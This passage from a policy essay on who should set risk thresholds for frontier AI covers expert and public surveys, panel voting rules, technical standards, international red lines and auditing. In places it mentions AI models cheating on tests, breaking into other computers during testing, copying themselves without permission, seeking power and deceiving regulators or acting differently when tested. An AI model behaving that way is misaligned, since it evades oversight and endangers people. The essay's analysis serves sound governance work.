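In the EU, developers choose their own tiers, but the Commission can dispute the choice and impose serious penalties. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary, so the public sees less than the common description implies. The White House accord doesn't fit that description either, because it doesn't call for companies to have thresholds.

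None of these governments has set a maximum probability for any harm from frontier AI, and the unreliability of the estimates is a good reason to hesitate. But a legislature could, without choosing a number, require each developer to estimate the probability of catastrophe its thresholds would allow, with a range and the main assumptions. It could also protect developers from penalties for honest estimates that later proved wrong. Company A would then no longer be worse off than Company B for being precise, and officials could see whether the risks that companies allow differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

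## Standards bodies, stakeholder panels and international red lines

Many people who study AI risk don't want companies or a single government to set thresholds alone. Some would give the decision to a panel that includes researchers, campaigners and the people most at risk. Others want standards bodies to decide how to measure risk, or countries to agree on a few things that no AI system may do. These ideas are compatible, but none establishes who makes the final decision on how much risk to accept.

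### What experts want

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and five colleagues invited 379 people to judge 98 statements for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published in August 2025. The invitees were 268 members of the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of them took part, scoring each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

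| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| A panel of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Of all the statements in the survey, respondents disagreed most strongly with leaving thresholds to companies. They agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

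The neutral score for governments and companies setting thresholds together is harder to explain. The questionnaire's example was governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them, which is close to how regulators of other dangerous industries work. Respondents may have disliked the arrangement because it left out everyone else. They wanted input from academics (1.43), civil society (1.28), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04), and were less keen on input from the general public (0.66).

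Some respondents warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave test design to specialists, but people don't need to know how a classifier works to have a view on how much pandemic risk is worth taking.

Respondents leaned towards expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62), but 32% were neutral, the highest share for any statement. They wanted both capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07). They agreed that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold should examine the model further before release (1.49), but were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for exceeding a threshold to block a release automatically. These answers fit the moderate numerical limit that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had proposed a few months earlier. However, the survey isn't fully independent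 support for their proposal, because Schuett led the survey and Anderljung responded to it.

People from the private sector answered some questions quite differently from everyone else.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to identify systems that need closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
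| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

None of these gaps concerns who should set thresholds. The last one matters most to the dispute over qualitative tiers and numerical limits, because a numerical limit on risk would shape a company's tiers by serving as the basis for its capability thresholds. Private-sector respondents were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the other respondents favoured it.

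The comparison probably involves only about 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, because the private-sector averages are all multiples of one twelfth and the other averages are all multiples of one thirty-third. "Private sector" also covers more than AI developers, since one named respondent works for the accountancy and consulting firm PwC.

The researchers call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They chose whom to invite, and about 61% of respondents who gave a location live in the United States, Britain or France. Fewer than 130 people answered the questions on who should set thresholds. The survey also didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have led people to assume they are. And respondents answered before the new laws of 2025 and the incidents of 2026, either of which might have changed their views of governments or companies.

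### How a panel would decide

The questionnaire described a stakeholder panel that might include governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people. It didn't specify how the panel would decide, so respondents who agreed with the idea may have had very different panels in mind.

Suppose five panel members each name the highest yearly chance of a disaster they would accept. A company representative says 1 in 1,000, an official and an economist each say 1 in 10,000, a researcher says 1 in 100,000, and a patient group says 1 in a million.

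| How the panel decides | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| It takes the average of the five figures | About 1 in 4,100 |
| It takes the middle figure, which a majority vote would tend to produce | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every member must find the risk acceptable | 1 in a million |

The strictest of these limits is over 200 times lower than the laxest, even though the panel members' views are the same in each case. Averaging favours the company because its figure is so much larger than the others. Requiring unanimity lets one member block almost any model. Whoever designs the panel and chooses its members therefore strongly influences the limit.

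Panels can also agree too easily. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the account of the UK AI Security Institute and OECD workshop in 2025, reports that participants warned against groupthink. They wanted people to regularly reassess the usual focus on weapons, hacking and autonomy against a broader range of possible harms. A panel of people who already work on those three areas would be unlikely to do so.

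The consultation on Britain's nuclear limits suggests a way to get some of the benefits of a panel without leaving the decision to a vote. The public could influence the limits, and it was clear which body was responsible for them. Similarly, a panel on AI risk could recommend a limit to a public body, which would have to explain in writing if it chose a different one.

### How much risk the public would accept

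Caputo and colleagues write that nobody has yet determined how society should choose a level of AI risk, and suggest surveying the people affected as one place to start. Regulators in other industries have often looked at risks people already take, such as driving, but the experts in Schuett's survey were neutral about doing that for AI (−0.02).

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). In the survey, 94% said they expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half wouldn't accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

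It is difficult to turn these answers into a limit. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Suppose people have a billion conversations with AI systems a day. If each conversation carried the same risk as a flight, AI would kill

1 billion ÷ 30 million × 365 = about 12,000 people a year.

If AI were allowed to cause only as many deaths as aviation does, the limit would be 150. Someone who asks for aviation-level safety could mean either of these, or just "very safe".

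The question about a 1% risk is clearer, but it only shows that half of the respondents would want a limit below 1%. Some of them might accept 1 in 1,000, and others might want a limit closer to Stuart Russell's 1 in 100 million a year. Noetel doesn't give a period for the 1% or explain how his team chose the sample. He also uses the results to argue for AI-specific regulation, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the survey with a range of smaller risks.

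People's answers about catastrophe may also be a poor guide to what they would give up to prevent one. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Some of these voters may not have meant "likely" literally, or may have thought politicians could do nothing about the risk. Either way, a regulator should be cautious about deriving a precise limit from such answers.

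Other surveys have asked who should make the rules, and the results depend heavily on the options offered. AIPI, a policy group that campaigns on AI safety, reported in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that American voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But when Gallup asked Americans who should be responsible for creating the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16% thought each company should write its own rules.

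Britons have similar doubts about self-regulation. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov found that 61% of Britons wanted stricter government regulation of AI testing, while 24% favoured industry self-regulation and voluntary codes.

Confidence in governments may depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI. Support for outside checks seems broader. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults and found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems and 80% supported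 letting the federal government block risky ones.

### What a technical standard could fix

A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree on how to do something, such as test a material or manage a hazard. An AI standard could set many of the choices that now make risk estimates hard to compare, including the baseline, the period, the unit of harm and the evidence a developer must keep. It could also specify how to score a test when a model cheats, a choice that made a large difference to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

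Caputo and colleagues want common methods partly so that governments can add up the risk from all companies, but they also want to leave companies room to experiment because nobody yet knows which methods are best. A standard could do both by requiring every developer to report one estimate made with a common method and letting developers add estimates made with other methods.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already have standards on AI risk, but Ziosi and colleagues find that these mainly address narrow AI systems, built for particular tasks, and largely predate frontier AI. Risk management usually begins by describing what a product is for and who will use it. A frontier model has too many uses to describe completely, so a developer also has to anticipate how people might misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues say methods for doing this are still immature and that most organisations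 don't list possible misuses systematically.

European standards could eventually matter more for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act lets them rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance, but only until a harmonised European standard is published. If that standard covered methods but not the acceptable level of risk, developers would still make the main decision themselves.

Some problems aren't ready for a standard. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish scientific disagreements, conflicts between AI companies' practices and established risk management, and failures by organisations to do what experts recommend. A standard can help most with the last of these, but it can't resolve a scientific disagreement such as the one in SaferAI's pilot study, where two groups of cybersecurity experts drew different conclusions from the same hacking puzzles. A committee that voted for one group's view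 would make companies' estimates more consistent without making them more accurate. It would do better to require developers to report both views.

The general standards also do not set an acceptable level of risk. Under ISO 31000, an organisation chooses its own criteria when planning and later compares its risks with them. Two companies could both follow that process carefully, one with a limit of 1 in 100 and the other with a limit of 1 in a million.

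A committee that controls the method also has some control over the level, though. Suppose a government intends its limit to apply to the upper end of a risk estimate, but a standards committee tells developers to report the median because it is more stable. With the thirtyfold range in the earlier example, the limit would become more than five times as lax without the number changing. The government should therefore choose the statistic along with the limit and leave the calculation method to the committee.

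AI companies would probably have a lot of influence on such a committee. Schuett and his co-authors note that these companies employ many AI safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions, so a committee without them would lack much of the available expertise. But the public may not trust rules the companies write. In Verasight's survey, 43% of Americans said regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protect the public. Governments could pay for independent experts to take part, and committees could publish who proposed each rule and why.

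### International red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. The table summarises them as they appear in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and lists a question that each leaves open.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What is unclear |
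|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Is approval enough if people don't also assist? |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | How much is undue? |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much is substantial, and compared with what? |
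| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large is a serious loss? |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How would they find out? |

The experts in Schuett's survey supported having red lines (1.01) and agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses one (1.27). Red lines appeal mainly because people who disagree about numbers can still agree on a prohibition, as scientists from rival countries did in Beijing. Governments have found this harder, and at Seoul in 2024, 27 nations promised only to develop shared risk thresholds. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

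The wording of international red lines is often no more precise than that of company tiers. One red line's "substantially increase" is as open to interpretation as Anthropic's "significantly help", and Anthropic at least specifies who receives the help. The red line also sets no baseline for the increase, so two governments could sign it and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

Red lines avoid one kind of vagueness because safeguards don't count. A company only has to decide whether a model has crossed the line, not whether its protections are sufficient. This makes it harder for a company to argue for a release, but it also makes a red line much stricter than a tier with similar wording. A government that took the red line on weapons literally might have had to forbid the release of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic judged to have reached its threshold for help with known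 weapons.

A company could reply that the line applies to an AI "system", which includes the classifiers that block dangerous requests. On that reading, a well-protected model doesn't increase anyone's ability to build a weapon. But someone would have to judge whether the protection is good enough, which makes the red line an ordinary capability tier. A treaty would need to specify whether "system" includes these safeguards.

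The other red lines raise similar problems. Whether the models behind the Hugging Face breach crossed the line on cyberattacks depends largely on what counts as a serious loss. A treaty could adopt a figure like California's $1 billion, but undue power would be harder to quantify.

Deception is the most awkward case, because a model that successfully crossed this line would leave its testers believing it hadn't. Regulators could ask developers to prove their models aren't deceptive, but current tests can't show this. They could also act on weaker evidence, such as a model behaving differently when it seems to detect a test. They would then have to decide how much suspicion justifies a ban, which again depends on how much risk they will accept.

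Red lines seem most useful for a small number of outcomes that almost everyone rejects and that evaluators can test for concretely. "No system may copy itself to an outside computer without permission" is a better candidate than "no system may seek undue power", because evaluators can build a realistic network and see whether the model copies itself out. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the model can't do it.

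### Dividing the work

Several of these proposals can be combined if different bodies make different decisions. Behrens and Özcan find that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and developers must show that their products meet it. For AI, a standards body could supply the methods and an accredited outside assessor could check the results. The table applies this division of roles to the hypothetical biological attack that would kill 1,000 people.

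| Who | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | The outer limit | A model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, judged on the mean estimate |
| Standards body | The method | How to run trials with novices, choose a baseline and combine expert estimates |
| Developer | The capability indicators | The model needs more safeguards if novices who use it succeed at laboratory tasks more than twice as often as novices who don't |
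| Accredited outsider | Whether the developer followed the rules | An auditor repeats some of the tests and reviews the calculation |

This arrangement leaves each decision to people reasonably well placed to make it, since the public body doesn't need to know how to test a model and the developer doesn't choose how much danger other people should face. Schuett's respondents also wanted accredited third parties to verify whether models exceed thresholds (1.28), and preferred them to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). They gave less support to a version that also allowed unaccredited auditors (0.46).

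But the bodies could all do their jobs properly and still allow too much risk. If a model that doubles novices' success in the laboratory also doubles the attack's 0.01% chance of success, it adds 0.5 in 10,000 a year, which is half the limit. But if the attack has five steps and the model doubles the chance of completing each one, the attack becomes 32 times as likely to succeed. With one attempt every two years, the model adds

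0.5 × (0.32% − 0.01%) = 0.155%, or 15.5 in 10,000 a year.

That is more than 15 times the limit, even though the model passed the developer's test and the auditor confirmed the result. The mistake is in the link between the test and the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in the 2025 workshop raised the same difficulty when they discussed translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. One body, preferably the regulator, should be responsible for approving that link, and auditors should have to examine it as well as the test results.

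Auditors may also be too lenient if developers choose and pay them. Suppose there are five accredited firms, and each has a 30% chance of approving a borderline model. If their judgements are independent and the developer can keep asking until one says yes, its chance of getting approval is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

Accreditation wouldn't prevent this, because every firm could be competent and honest. A regulator could prevent it by assigning the auditor itself, or by requiring developers to disclose every audit they commission. It could also charge developers a fee and use it to pay the auditors, so that auditors didn't depend on a developer for their next contract.

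Timing is another difficulty, because a developer that releases models every few months can't wait years for a committee to agree on a new test. The public body could review its limit every few years, the standards body could update its methods every year, and developers could revise their indicators for each model. If a new danger appeared before there was a standard for it, the regulator could set a temporary rule, much as aviation regulators ask for extra caution when a new system lacks data.

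The arrangement fails more completely if the public body never sets a limit. Standards bodies could still write methods and auditors could still check companies, but only against the level of risk each company had chosen for itself. This is a realistic danger because the EU and California already require companies to follow procedures without specifying how much risk is acceptable. The auditors' approval might make the public less likely to notice that no public body had set a limit.

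A limit set by one country also does not protect the rest of the world from models developed elsewhere. Governments could agree on a few red lines as a common minimum and let each country set stricter limits for models sold within its borders. A country that wanted to attract developers might still interpret the red lines loosely. Other countries would need a way to check its compliance, such as having auditors from one country repeat another's tests, but developers and governments may be unwilling to share their most capable models with a rival's experts.
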